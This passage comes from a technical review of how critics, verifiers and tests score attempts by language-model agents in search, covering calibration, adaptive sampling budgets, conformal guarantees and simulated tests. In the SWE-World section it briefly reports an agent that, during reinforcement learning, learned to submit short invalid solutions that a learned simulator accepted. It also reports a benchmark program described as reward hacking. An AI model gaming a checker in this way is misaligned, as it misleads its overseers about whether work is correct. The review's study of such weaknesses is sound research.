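| R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.126 |

For five of the six policies, a critic that always output zero would have had an ECE similar to or lower than the corrected critic's. The corrected critic is clearly better only for R1-Qwen-7B, with an ECE of 0.069 compared with about 0.14 for the always-zero critic. The comparison is approximate because longer attempts contribute more states to the average.

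Using only MATH questions, the correction taught the critic to give low scores to AIME problems, which a fixed conversion could not do. These scores are useful for deciding which problems to pass to a stronger model, but they don't show that the critic can pick out the few promising attempts at a hard problem.

The equal-weight error suggests that a critic often can't be recalibrated. For Llama-3.1-8B, this error is 0.399, five times the ordinary ECE, because most states fall in bins where the scores are accurate, while the bins with few states have large errors. The one-sided Brier score shows that most of the remaining squared error for this policy comes from overestimates. Those few overrated states matter more to a search than ECE suggests.

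### Adaptive budgets

The corrected scores also set the number of attempts in best-of-N, through the budget formula derived earlier. Park and colleagues used the 10% quantile, a target of 99% and a maximum of 64 attempts. The critic makes its estimate from the question alone, before the policy has written anything. In this table, "share" is the average number of attempts as a percentage of the maximum:

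| Policy | MATH500: 64 attempts | MATH500: adaptive | Share | AIME: 64 attempts | AIME: adaptive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.6% | 75.4% | 25% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 34% | 18.3% | 12.2% | 97% |
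| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |

On MATH500, the adaptive budgets used 36% to 77% fewer attempts and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points. The easiest problems received about a quarter as many attempts as the hardest. On AIME, every policy allocated more than 90% of the full budget when it used the corrected critic, so few attempts were saved.

For R1-Qwen-7B, the strongest policy, adaptive best-of-N solved 18.0% of the AIME problems and the fixed budget solved 26.7%. The adaptive budget was 4% smaller, which can't plausibly explain that gap. For Qwen2.5-7B, the adaptive version was ahead by 7.2 points. The adaptive figures average 100 trials per question, but every fixed-budget figure matches a whole number of problems out of 60, which suggests a single run. Chance in that run is a likely reason for the gaps in both directions, so the AIME results don't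 show whether adapting the budget helps or hurts.

The uncorrected critic's scores did not produce useful budgets. On MATH500 they led to an average of 1.04 attempts per question, and accuracy stayed at the level of a single attempt. The formula assigns a single attempt only when the score is at least 0.99, so the critic must have scored nearly every question that high. A process reward model is trained to find faulty steps, and a question without a solution has none. The uncorrected critic is therefore a weak baseline.

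On MATH500, the Math-Shepherd critic's uncorrected scores led to an average of 5.5 attempts per question, while its corrected scores led to between 7 and 41, depending on the policy. Correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 32.1% to 36.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.5% despite a slightly larger budget. Correction can therefore help a weak policy that needs many attempts without helping a strong one.

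Calibration can't fix a critic that ranks attempts badly. A third critic, ReasonEval, had this fault even though its scores were already fairly well calibrated. R1-Qwen-7B solved 75.6% of MATH500 problems in one attempt, but only 62.8% when ReasonEval chose among 64 attempts. The Qwen critic was much better at choosing, although its scores were less well calibrated.

Park and colleagues also adapted the size of a beam search, by keeping fewer partial solutions or by trying fewer continuations of each. For four policies, accuracy on MATH500 changed by at most 2.2 points. The other two did considerably better with the smaller search. R1-Llama-8B solved 70.2% of problems with the full beam, 83.2% when the search kept fewer partial solutions and 85.4% when it tried fewer continuations. Both smaller searches used less than 40% of the full beam's computation. These results fit the earlier evidence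 that selecting too aggressively on a critic's scores can hurt performance, though each figure comes from a single run.

### What a conformal guarantee assumes

Park and colleagues support the cautious estimate with a theorem from conformal prediction, a set of statistical methods that use a model's errors on held-out data to set guaranteed bounds. The procedure for critics has four steps.

1. The researcher divides the labelled states at random into two sets and trains the quantile estimate on one of them.
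2. For each state in the other set, the program calculates how far the estimate exceeds the observed success rate.
3. It sorts these errors and picks one near the top. With 99 held-out states and a 10% risk, it takes the 90th smallest.
4. It subtracts this error from the estimate for any new state.

If the new state comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking. It falls within the first 90 places 90% of the time, and in those cases the lowered estimate doesn't exceed the true value. This holds for any critic, however bad, because the program subtracts more when the critic's errors are larger.

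The theorem combines this bound with the budget formula. If the estimate is too high for at most a share $\tilde\beta$ of new states, and the formula aims for a success probability of $C$, then

$$\Pr(\text{success})\ge C(1-\tilde\beta).$$

With $C=0.99$ and $\tilde\beta=0.1$, this is 89%.

The argument requires the held-out states and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. States from more MATH questions can satisfy this condition, but states from AIME questions don't, because those questions are systematically harder than the held-out ones. States that a tree search selects for their high scores don't satisfy it either, even if the tasks are familiar. Steps from the same solution aren't independent samples, so a careful application would hold out whole questions.

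The guarantee of success also assumes that the budget has no maximum and that the system always recognises a correct attempt. If attempts are capped at 64, a policy that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 47% chance of solving it at least once. The bound also holds on average over all new states, so an estimate that is never too high on the easy 80% of tasks but too high on half of the hard 20% still meets a 10% limit.

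### Critics that estimate their own uncertainty

A critic could be more useful under unfamiliar conditions if it also estimated how reliable its scores were. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) built such a critic in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, in response to their earlier finding that critic-guided search performs worse than repeated sampling as the number of solutions grows.

Their critic replaces the single score with a range of possible scores. A language model first converts the partial solution into a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$, and a small final layer, the ensemble head, computes

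$$v=\mathbf{x}\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{x}(\mathbf{W}+\mathbf{W}_0)\boldsymbol\zeta^{\top}.$$

The term $\mathbf{x}\mathbf{b}$ is the ordinary score. The other term varies with $\boldsymbol\zeta$, a list of ten random numbers redrawn for each sample. Training adjusts $\mathbf{W}$ but leaves the random weights in $\mathbf{W}_0$ fixed.

During training, the program switches on one of the ten components at a time, with a positive or negative sign, and trains every version to predict the same outcome. The random weights only add error to these predictions, so $\mathbf{W}$ learns to cancel their effect. It does so well for kinds of partial solution that are common in the training data. For unfamiliar kinds, the random weights still affect the predictions, so the sampled scores spread out.

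The search then uses Group Thompson Sampling to choose which partial solutions to keep:

1. The program draws one random $\boldsymbol\zeta$ and uses it to score all the candidates.
2. It keeps the candidate with the highest score.
3. It draws a new $\boldsymbol\zeta$, scores the candidates again and keeps the new winner. If it has already kept that candidate, it draws again.
4. It continues until it has kept the required number. If too many draws in a row produce no new winner, it fills the place with a random candidate.

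Suppose one candidate has an average score of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An ordinary critic always ranks the first higher. If the two scores vary independently and follow normal distributions, the second scores higher in 31% of draws, so the search has a fair chance of keeping it.

The researchers tested Mistral 7B on GSM8K and measured coverage, as in their earlier study:

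| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Search with an ordinary critic | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Search with the uncertainty-aware critic | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

With 16 solutions, modelling uncertainty removed most, but not all, of the search's disadvantage against repeated sampling. The search still used far more computation. With only one solution, the uncertainty-aware critic did 7.6 points worse than the ordinary one, because occasionally choosing a lower-scoring candidate helps only when the search keeps others as well.

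It isn't clear how much of the gain came from knowing which scores were unreliable and how much came from selecting candidates more randomly. Greater variety improves coverage, and the same researchers had earlier found that nearly random selection kept more viable candidates than strict ranking. In the new experiments, Group Thompson Sampling outperformed always keeping the candidates most likely to be best, though both used the same uncertainty estimates. Ranking candidates by their average score plus one standard deviation did worse than the ordinary critic. A comparison with equally random selection that ignored uncertainty would separate the two effects.

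These tests used the standard GSM8K training and test problems, so they don't show whether the critic can detect unfamiliar tasks. Yu and colleagues report that uncertainty was ineffective on the harder MATH dataset, where the critic was poor. They also warn that a critic can be confident and wrong. If the training data contains many examples of a misleading pattern, all ten components will learn it and agree.

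### Learning from past judgments

The corrections described so far have all been tested on mathematics. In *Critic Experience Bank*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use websites, mobile apps and a command line. Before the agent carries out a proposed action, their critic estimates whether the action will be productive. This estimate differs from the probability of completing the task, since a productive action can belong to an attempt that later fails.

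The critic is a prompted language model whose weights never change. It improves by consulting records of its earlier judgments:

1. The critic scores each action before the agent takes it.
2. When the attempt ends, a language model reads the whole trajectory and marks every step as productive or unproductive, by a majority of five votes.
3. The program stores each action with its context, its result, the mark and the critic's original score.
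4. For a new action, the program finds the two most similar productive records and the two most similar unproductive ones, and adds them to the critic's prompt.

The critic then has access to its past scores and their outcomes, such as a 0.9 for clicking a similar button on an earlier task, where the click achieved nothing. The method needs no human labels while the agent is in use.

Zeng and colleagues tested three critics on four benchmarks, and compared the method with six others that need no training. It had the best or equal best ECE, Brier score and AUROC in all twelve combinations. The researchers then removed parts of the method for GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks:

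| Version | ECE | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No stored records | 0.318 | 0.672 |
| Random records from the bank | 0.218 | 0.682 |
| Productive records only | 0.241 | 0.671 |
| Full method | 0.176 | 0.704 |

Random records account for 70% of the improvement in ECE but less than a third of the improvement in AUROC. Almost any examples of its past judgments seem to make the critic less overconfident, but it needs examples that resemble the current case to judge which actions are better.

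Even with the full method, the critic was still badly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.206. Only 19.4% of the steps in this test were productive, so a critic that always answered 0.194 would have scored better, at 0.156, although nobody would know the right constant in advance in a new deployment.

The outcome labels may be part of the problem. Under the rules, any step that differs from the recorded human solution counts as unproductive, even if it would also have worked. With more lenient labels from GPT-5.4, the method's ECE was 0.076, its Brier score was 0.159 and its AUROC was 0.835. GPT-5.4 was also the critic, so the critic and the judge may have made some of the same mistakes, although a Qwen critic reached a similar AUROC of 0.828.

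Search depends more on whether the critic can find the bad steps within a task. In a simulation, a perfect reviewer corrected the three lowest-scoring steps in each Mind2Web attempt. With scores from the critic that used the bank, this raised the share of attempts with no wrong steps from 2.1% to 23.7%. The share was 22.6% with scores from a critic that reasoned about each action without the bank, and 34.9% when the reviewer was given only steps that were actually wrong. The bank's advantage within tasks is therefore much smaller than the improvement in ECE would suggest.

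The bank started empty and filled with attempts from the benchmark the researchers tested it on. Over a sequence of 150 web tasks, the difference in ECE between the critics with and without a bank grew to 0.142. This is good evidence that a critic can adapt to a stream of related tasks. It doesn't show what happens when the agent moves from websites to a command line and most of the stored records are irrelevant.

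### Scoring progress instead of position

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, tried to reduce overconfidence by changing what they asked the critic to rate. Their agents answer questions that require several web-style searches of Wikipedia. The critic rates how much the latest step helped, rather than the whole state, with a whole number from −4 to +4. The program adds this number to the previous state's score. Scores run from 1 to 10 and start at 1. A repeated search that finds nothing new should get zero or less, however good the earlier steps were.

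The program divides the scores by 10 and uses them to choose which state to extend. The chance of choosing a state is proportional to $V^{1/\rho}$, where $V$ is the state's score and $\rho$ is the share of the budget that remains. Suppose two states score 0.8 and 0.4. The search chooses the higher-scoring one 67% of the time with its full budget, 80% with half left and 97% with a fifth left. It explores early and concentrates on the highest-scoring states near the end. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't affect these probabilities, but adding a constant does.

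The method performed well on four sets of questions. With a budget of five searches, GPT-OSS-20B gave exactly the right answer 33.8% of the time on average. Majority voting over separate attempts reached 33.4% with 20 searches. With a budget of ten, the researchers added the components one at a time:

| Method | Average exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate attempts with majority voting | 26.8% |
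| Tree search with random choice of states | 21.5% |
| Tree search with the critic | 30.9% |
| Tree search with the critic and budget-based selection | 38.8% |

Tree search did worse than separate attempts until the critic guided it, and adjusting the selection to the remaining budget then added nearly eight points. These experiments don't test whether scoring progress, rather than whole states, reduces the critic's overconfidence. Testing that would require building a version of the critic that rates whole states and comparing both versions' scores with actual success rates.

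The change of format may not be enough. The prompt still defines what each level from 1 to 10 means, so the critic needs an absolute scale to choose a sensible increase. Errors can also accumulate. If the critic gives one point too many on every second step, a state six steps from the start will score 0.3 too high after the division by 10. This would affect the decision to answer, which the program makes at a score of 0.8.

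Li and colleagues also prove that the search will reach an answer with high probability if its budget is large enough. The proof assumes that there is a path along which the critic's score rises by at least a fixed amount at every step. It doesn't show that the answer will be correct, and an overconfident critic would satisfy the assumption more easily than an accurate one.

### Scoring the candidates together

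All of these critics score one candidate at a time. But a correction can also use the other candidates' scores, which help show how hard the task is. The Multi-Sequence Verifier of Kim and colleagues learns this kind of correction from data.

After a policy writes $N$ solutions to a problem, the verifier takes as input the policy's internal representation of each final answer and the share of solutions that agree with it. A single transformer layer compares the representations within each solution, between solutions with the same answer and across the whole set. The verifier then predicts the probability that each answer is correct, and gives equivalent answers the same score.

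The verifier was trained on the DeepMath-103K collection, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and tested on five other sets of mathematics problems. On AIME, scoring 64 solutions together roughly halved the Brier score compared with a small classifier that judged each solution alone. The same verifier trained on single solutions did no better than that classifier, so the improvement came from comparing solutions and not from the larger network.

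The verifier also chose better answers to the same problem, an improvement that better recognition of hard problems could not explain, though that alone could have lowered its Brier score. On AMC12, another school competition, it reached 58.7% accuracy with 64 solutions, compared with 55.2% for the best alternative. Its scores were also better calibrated on the answers it selected, where the optimizer's curse affects an ordinary critic most. The benefit became clear only with 16 or more solutions.

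Better scores also let the system stop sooner. In another version, the verifier scores provisional answers while the policy is still writing, and the system stops when an answer's score passes a threshold. On MATH, this version matched the highest accuracy of the single-solution critics using less than half as many tokens. The verifier takes 0.006 seconds to score 16 solutions, whereas a language model that writes out a comparison of them takes about 130 seconds.

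These results show that a correction can carry over to new sets of mathematics problems when the policy stays the same. Changing the policy requires retraining the verifier, because the verifier takes that policy's internal representations as input. Developers who can use a model only through a commercial interface usually cannot access these representations.

It is also hard to count how many of an agent's attempts agree, because two correct changes to a program may look quite different. The verifier may not depend heavily on that count. When Kim and colleagues trained and tested it with random guesses about which answers matched, its accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%. With the same guesses, the accuracy of weighted voting fell from 32.1% to 24.6%. Using the verifier in a tree search would require a further step, because it compares answers, and most branches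 of an unfinished search have no answer yet.

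## What do tests and other external checks add to a critic's score?

Recalibration changes how a program uses a critic's score, but it usually adds no new evidence about the attempt. An external check does, because it draws on something outside the critic's judgment, such as a test result or the contents of a database after the agent has finished. Researchers use five main kinds:

| Check | When a search can use it | Main weakness |
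|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Whenever the code runs | They miss cases that nobody wrote a test for |
| Tests written by a model | After the model has studied the task | The model may misunderstand the task |
| Output of an executed action | After every action | Wrong code often runs without an error |
| Inspection of the final state | When an attempt ends | It needs a live copy of the environment |
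| A second agent that gathers evidence | Usually when an attempt ends | It is slow and can misjudge its evidence |

Most of these checks evaluate finished attempts, so they suit best-of-N better than tree search. In software repair, for example, regression tests check that existing features still work, and reproduction tests check that the reported bug is gone. An agent that has changed nothing passes every regression test, and an agent one line away from a correct fix may fail every reproduction test, so neither result shows which of two unfinished branches is closer to success.

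Execution output is available after every action and can help a critic a great deal, as it did for Chen and colleagues' critics of database queries, but the critic still has to interpret it. A search can also complete each branch and check the finished version, but this requires a full attempt and a full check for each one.

A benchmark's hidden tests determine whether an attempt counts as a success, but an agent working on a real bug report wouldn't have them. A realistic experiment therefore can't let the search use them.

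### Why a check should make different mistakes from the critic

Averaging more judgments from one critic reduces only its random errors. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model compared successful and failed attempts at the same command-line tasks. It scored the successful attempt higher in 74.7% of pairs with one evaluation and in 77.5% with the average of 16. The researchers attribute the diminishing gains to errors that the evaluations share on harder examples.

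A test can correct such errors if the wrong attempts that fool the critic tend to fail the test. Suppose a calibrated critic gives an attempt a score of $r$, and the attempt then passes a test. Bayes' rule gives the new odds of success:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{correct}\mid r,\text{pass})}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid r,\text{pass})}=\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{correct},r)}{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid\text{wrong},r)}.$$

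A critic's score of 0.7 puts the odds of success at 7 to 3 before the test. If 90% of the correct attempts with this score pass the test, as do 10% of the wrong ones, a pass raises the probability of success to 0.95 and a failure lowers it to 0.21. If half of the wrong ones pass, a pass raises the probability only to 0.81. If 90% of them pass, either result leaves the probability at 0.7.

How much a test adds to a critic's score depends on how often it passes wrong attempts that the critic scores highly. A test may reject 90% of all wrong attempts but pass most of these, for instance because neither the test nor the critic accounts for a particular unusual input. This is more likely when the same model acts as the critic and writes the tests, since the same misinterpretation of the task can affect both.

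Shared evidence can cause the same problem. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* describes a system in which language-model agents check a finished attempt. In one task, an agent had to find the document with the fifth-highest similarity to a query, but it ranked the documents incorrectly. The checking agents compared its answer with that same incorrect ranking, found that they matched, and scored the attempt 0.9998.

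When a stronger model ran the checks, the system did not fully accept this attempt. But both models accepted a failed attempt to recover a database because their checks relied on the database that the agent had repaired. A stronger model may find better evidence, but it can still trust evidence that the original agent produced.

### The ceiling set by false positives

A system with tests can keep sampling until an attempt passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when some wrong attempts pass too. Suppose each attempt is correct with probability $p$, correct attempts always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability $f$. The chance that an accepted attempt is correct is then

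$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

This is the ceiling given earlier for an imperfect verifier, in the case where it never rejects a correct attempt. If 10% of attempts are correct ($p=0.1$) and the verifier passes 5% of wrong ones ($f=0.05$), then on average 10 in every 100 attempts are correct and 4.5 are wrong but pass. An accepted attempt is therefore correct 69% of the time, however often the system resamples. With $p=0.5$, the figure is 95%. A stronger model that solved the task 75% of the time in one attempt would beat the model with $p=0.1$ at any sampling budget.

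Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks from 2021. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then checked them with the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Accepted solutions from weaker models were wrong more often, and the error rate fell almost linearly as single-attempt accuracy rose. Some of the weaker models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples.

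The mistakes were often simple. One solution was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to integers. It passed because the original tests used only integers.

Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models write more fragile solutions. But the formula alone would produce part of this pattern. In the example above, the tests reject 95% of wrong attempts at both values of $p$, yet 31% of accepted attempts are wrong when $p$ is 0.1 and 5% when $p$ is 0.5.

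The researchers also gave each accepted solution a reward of 1 if it was correct and subtracted a penalty if it was wrong. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in this comparison, even though the scoring did not penalize computation. Further attempts did harm because the models solved the easy tasks quickly, which left mostly hard tasks, where a passing solution was more likely to be wrong.

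For a simple example, suppose half the tasks are easy, with $p=0.9$, and half are hard, with $p=0.02$, while $f$ is 0.05 for both:

| Result | One attempt | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct solution | 46% | 64% |
| Accepts a wrong solution | 3% | 36% |
| Accepts nothing | 51% | 0% |
| Average reward with a penalty of 4 | 0.35 | −0.79 |

Resampling adds 18 percentage points of correct solutions and 33 points of wrong ones. A calibrated critic could help by predicting which tasks are hard, so that the system stops working on them early.

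The models and benchmarks in this study are now mainly of historical interest. The study also used tests written by people. Tests written by a model may reject correct solutions as well as accept wrong ones, and Stroebl and colleagues left that question to later work.

### Errors in the tests of agent benchmarks

A case in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* shows that newer agent benchmarks can also accept wrong solutions. One Terminal-Bench 2.1 task required a program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and its eigenvector faster than a standard library does. One agent's program passed the benchmark's tests, but the checking agents tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the program returned a wrong eigenvector.

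The benchmark missed the fault because its correctness tests use only one matrix of each size from 2 to 10. Its speed test runs on 100 more matrices of each size but doesn't check the answers. The paper calls the program reward hacking, but the counterexample combines numbers around $10^{23}$ with numbers smaller than 1, so an ordinary rounding bug could also explain the failure.

Test scripts can also reject correct work. *Agentic Reward Modeling* compared the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, with human judgments of the same attempts. The scripts counted 55.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts as successful, while the paper's accuracy figures imply that people counted about 65%. For a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the figures are 22.4% and about 30%.

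Such errors don't limit what resampling can achieve, because a system can keep sampling until a correct attempt passes. But they distort measurements of calibration. A critic whose average score matched Claude's human-judged success rate would appear to overestimate success by about nine percentage points if measured against the scripts.

### Tests combined with a learned critic

Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, compared tests with a learned critic and then combined them. Their 32-billion-parameter agent attempted each SWE-bench Verified task 26 times. Its success rate with one attempt was 34.4%, and at least one of the 26 attempts succeeded on 64.4% of tasks.

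In the test-based method, a second trained agent explored the repository and wrote a script of ten tests. The method first ran the repository's existing regression tests and gave zero to every code change that did worse on them than the best candidate. The other changes earned one point for each new test they passed. The learned critic was a 14-billion-parameter model that read the whole attempt and predicted whether it was correct.

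Selecting with either method alone levelled off at 42–43%, but combining them reached 51%. Each method alone achieved just over a quarter of the possible improvement over a single attempt, while the combination achieved 55% of it.

Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to the two methods' different weaknesses. Tests check what the code does, but several candidates often pass the same number of them. A learned critic can separate these candidates, but features such as the agent's stated reasoning can bias its score. Suppose four of 26 candidates pass all ten tests and only one of the four is correct. A random choice among the four would be wrong 75% of the time, but the critic now has to rank only those four, and attempts that merely sound convincing may already have failed the tests.

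The training repositories didn't overlap with those in SWE-bench, so the gain held for unfamiliar projects. But the tasks were all still repairs to Python code, so the gain wasn't tested in a new domain. Shum and colleagues note that DeepSWE also improved selection by combining tests with a learned critic. These gains are evidence of better ranking, but they don't establish whether the combined scores match success rates.

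### Simulated tests

Running tests for every candidate requires a working copy of each project, which can be hard to build and store. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to predict the test results. The model reads the proposed code change and the tests, reasons about what would happen, writes a test report, and predicts whether every required test would pass. To choose among candidates, the program runs the model three times on each one and averages the predictions.

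Using this model to select one of eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. Two earlier critics that scored attempts directly reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same kind of candidates.

The comparison strongly favours the simulated tests, because the simulator also receives the benchmark's hidden tests and the reference solution, which the earlier critics don't get. An agent fixing a new bug would have neither, so the 68.2% doesn't show how well the method would select attempts in practice. A fairer experiment would give the simulator only tests that an agent could have written.

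Even with the answer available, the simulator made many mistakes. When the 32-billion-parameter version predicted that an attempt would pass, it was right 77.9% of the time. The 72-billion-parameter version did about as well, at 78.0%. Sun and colleagues report accuracy and selection results but don't compare the averaged predictions with success rates, so the study doesn't establish whether the scores are calibrated.

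In a comparison using 4,000 training examples, writing out the reasoning raised prediction accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. During reinforcement learning with a simulator that didn't write out its reasoning, the agent learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the simulator accepted. Like any other learned critic, a simulated test can have systematic errors that an agent can learn to exploit.

Sun and colleagues also simulated the output of commands the agent ran while working. An agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of the tasks with real output and 60.2% with the best simulator, even though the simulator had access to the reference solution. The 8.2-point difference is a direct estimate of what real execution added in this setting.

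### Inspecting the environment after an attempt

A recording of an attempt can omit the evidence that matters most. A screenshot may show that an agent clicked "Save", for example, but not whether the file is in the right folder. The system in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, called VAGEN, gives a verifying agent access to the environment in which the first agent worked. It proceeds from cheap evidence to expensive evidence:

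1. The verifier looks at the last screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions.
2. If these don't settle the matter, it looks at earlier screenshots.
3. If the answer is still unclear, it runs commands or operates the computer itself to inspect files, settings or web pages.

Checking a task in this way is often easier than completing it. An agent that buys a book has to find the shop, search for the title and pay, while the verifier only has to look at the order page.

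The researchers compared VAGEN with methods that only judge a recording and with ProRe, an earlier method that also inspects the environment. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of attempts they classified correctly. The OSWorld figures use human judgments as the truth:

| Method | OSWorld, attempts by Claude | OSWorld, attempts by UI-TARS | AndroidWorld, attempts by Claude | AndroidWorld, attempts by UI-TARS |
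|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge of a recording | 84.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% | 88.8% |
| ProRe | 87.3% | 88.4% | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.2% |

Access to the environment explains much of the gain. Without tools to interact with it, VAGEN's accuracy on Claude's desktop attempts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, about the same as the best judge working from a recording. These two figures are lower than those in the table because they treat the test scripts' results as correct. The ability to operate the computer mattered most, since removing only the command-line tools lowered accuracy by about one point.

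VAGEN also limits the evidence that the verifier and the agent have in common. Before the check, another model summarises what the agent saw and did, leaving out its plans and opinions. For the weaker agent, keeping the original reasoning lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 82.8%. For Claude, whose reasoning was presumably more reliable, the difference was only 0.3 points.

The gains carried over from desktop computers to Android phones, where VAGEN had no command-line tools, but they were smaller. VAGEN's lead over ProRe was 1.7 points for each agent, or two tasks out of 116.

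VAGEN also improved the selection of attempts on OSWorld, where choosing among five attempts with VAGEN matched the results of other methods choosing among eight. The verifier rates its confidence in each verdict as low, medium or high, and the program uses this rating to choose among attempts judged successful. The main results don't report how often the verdicts at each level are right, so they don't measure calibration.

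A check can change the environment it inspects, for example by editing a file. The researchers therefore limited repeated checks to read-only actions, which let them run several checks without resetting the machine. In a tree search, this limit would also leave an unfinished branch ready to continue, although the check was designed for finished attempts.

### Scoring an attempt or investigating it

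The method in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* scores attempts without gathering new evidence. A language model reads two recorded attempts and rates each on a 20-level scale. The program averages all the levels, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them, instead of taking the most likely level. Two attempts that would both round to 5 out of 5 can therefore have different scores.

An ordinary judge with a five-level scale evaluated a pair of attempts at speeding up a database query 100 times. It gave a tie 88 times and preferred the correct attempt the other 12. Averaging over the same five levels removed the ties and ranked the correct attempt first 69 times, and using 20 levels raised this to 77. Finer scores can recover information lost to rounding, but they don't help when the recording of an attempt doesn't show its fault.

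Kwok and colleagues used this method to choose among several attempts at tasks in three benchmarks, without training a critic for any of them:

| Benchmark | Candidates per task | Average of one attempt | Selected attempt | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3, from different models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 5 | 70.2% | 73.3% | – |

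The gains extend to different domains but are modest. On Terminal-Bench, the improvement is three tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench, the best of the three models solved 76.8% of the tasks alone, so choosing among all three added only 1.4 points.

The paper describes its scores as calibrated, but its evidence concerns ranking. For example, it reports that a finer scale increased the average score gap between successful and failed attempts relative to the variation in that gap. Halving every score would change the calibration but leave this ratio the same.

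The formula that converts scores to preferences also rules out calibration for clear cases. If $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the scores of two attempts on a scale from 0 to 1, the probability that the first is better is

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}.$$

Even if one attempt scores 1 and the other 0, this probability is only 0.73. The program can still use the probability to rank attempts, but not as the chance that the first attempt is better.

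Kwok and colleagues also scored unfinished attempts, which is closer to how a tree search uses a critic. The rank correlation between step number and score averaged 0.85 for successful attempts and 0.77 for failed ones. Scores therefore tended to rise during failed attempts too, so a rising score is only weak evidence that an attempt will succeed. A score equal to the step number would have a correlation of 1 for both.

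The system in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* investigates an attempt instead of scoring a recording of it. One agent turns the task description into a list of requirements without seeing the attempt, so it can't adapt them to what the attempt achieved. Other agents propose tests or inspections, run them on the final files, and review the results. Fixed rules then combine the results into a verdict ranging from refuted to verified. If the system can't carry out a necessary check, it withholds full approval.

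The earlier comparison of this system with *LLM-as-a-Verifier*'s scoring method covered 89 tasks, but only 36 had both successful and failed attempts to choose from. On those 36, the system picked a successful attempt 30 times and the scoring method did so 24 times, with both using the same model.

This comparison overstates the advantage of gathering evidence in two ways. First, the shared model didn't provide token probabilities, so the scoring method had to work without its central feature. With a different model that did provide them, the method succeeded on about 28 tasks. Second, the researchers counted a tie for first place as a success if any of the tied attempts was correct, but a real system would have to choose one and would sometimes choose wrongly.

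Investigating also takes much longer. One check took tens of minutes, while producing an attempt took about three minutes. A search that examined 20 states this way would take hours on a single task.

The same system can check an agent's claims while it is still working. The agent submits intermediate claims, and the system returns any counterexamples with its next response. The researchers tested this on public problems from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, on Terminal-Bench, and on CyberGym, where agents look for inputs that crash vulnerable software:

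| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without checks | Solved with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym | 50 | 37 | 45 |

The improvement appeared in all three domains without training specific to any of them. But the checks made runs take about ten times as long, and on the first two benchmarks the system sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without approval. The researchers ran each task once with the checks and once without. Testing an agent with the same extra time and the same instruction to continue, but no counterexamples, would show how much of the gain came from the counterexamples themselves.

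## Does acting on a critic's warning during a run improve results?

A program can use a critic's score to choose among finished attempts or to interrupt an agent that is still working, as the counterexamples in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* did. If the program picks the wrong finished attempt, a better check could still find the correct one, but a bad interruption can stop the agent from producing the correct answer at all.

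### One critic, three agents

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, tested interruptions with a 0.6-billion-parameter critic. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at GAIA and at HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. They labeled each step with the final outcome of its attempt. On held-out tasks from the same benchmarks, the critic distinguished steps of failed attempts from steps of successful ones with an AUROC of 0.936.

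When the predicted chance of failure passed 0.6, the program intervened in one of two ways. A rollback undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. A warning left the action in place and told the agent that the action might lead to failure. Each attempt allowed 15 actions and three interventions.

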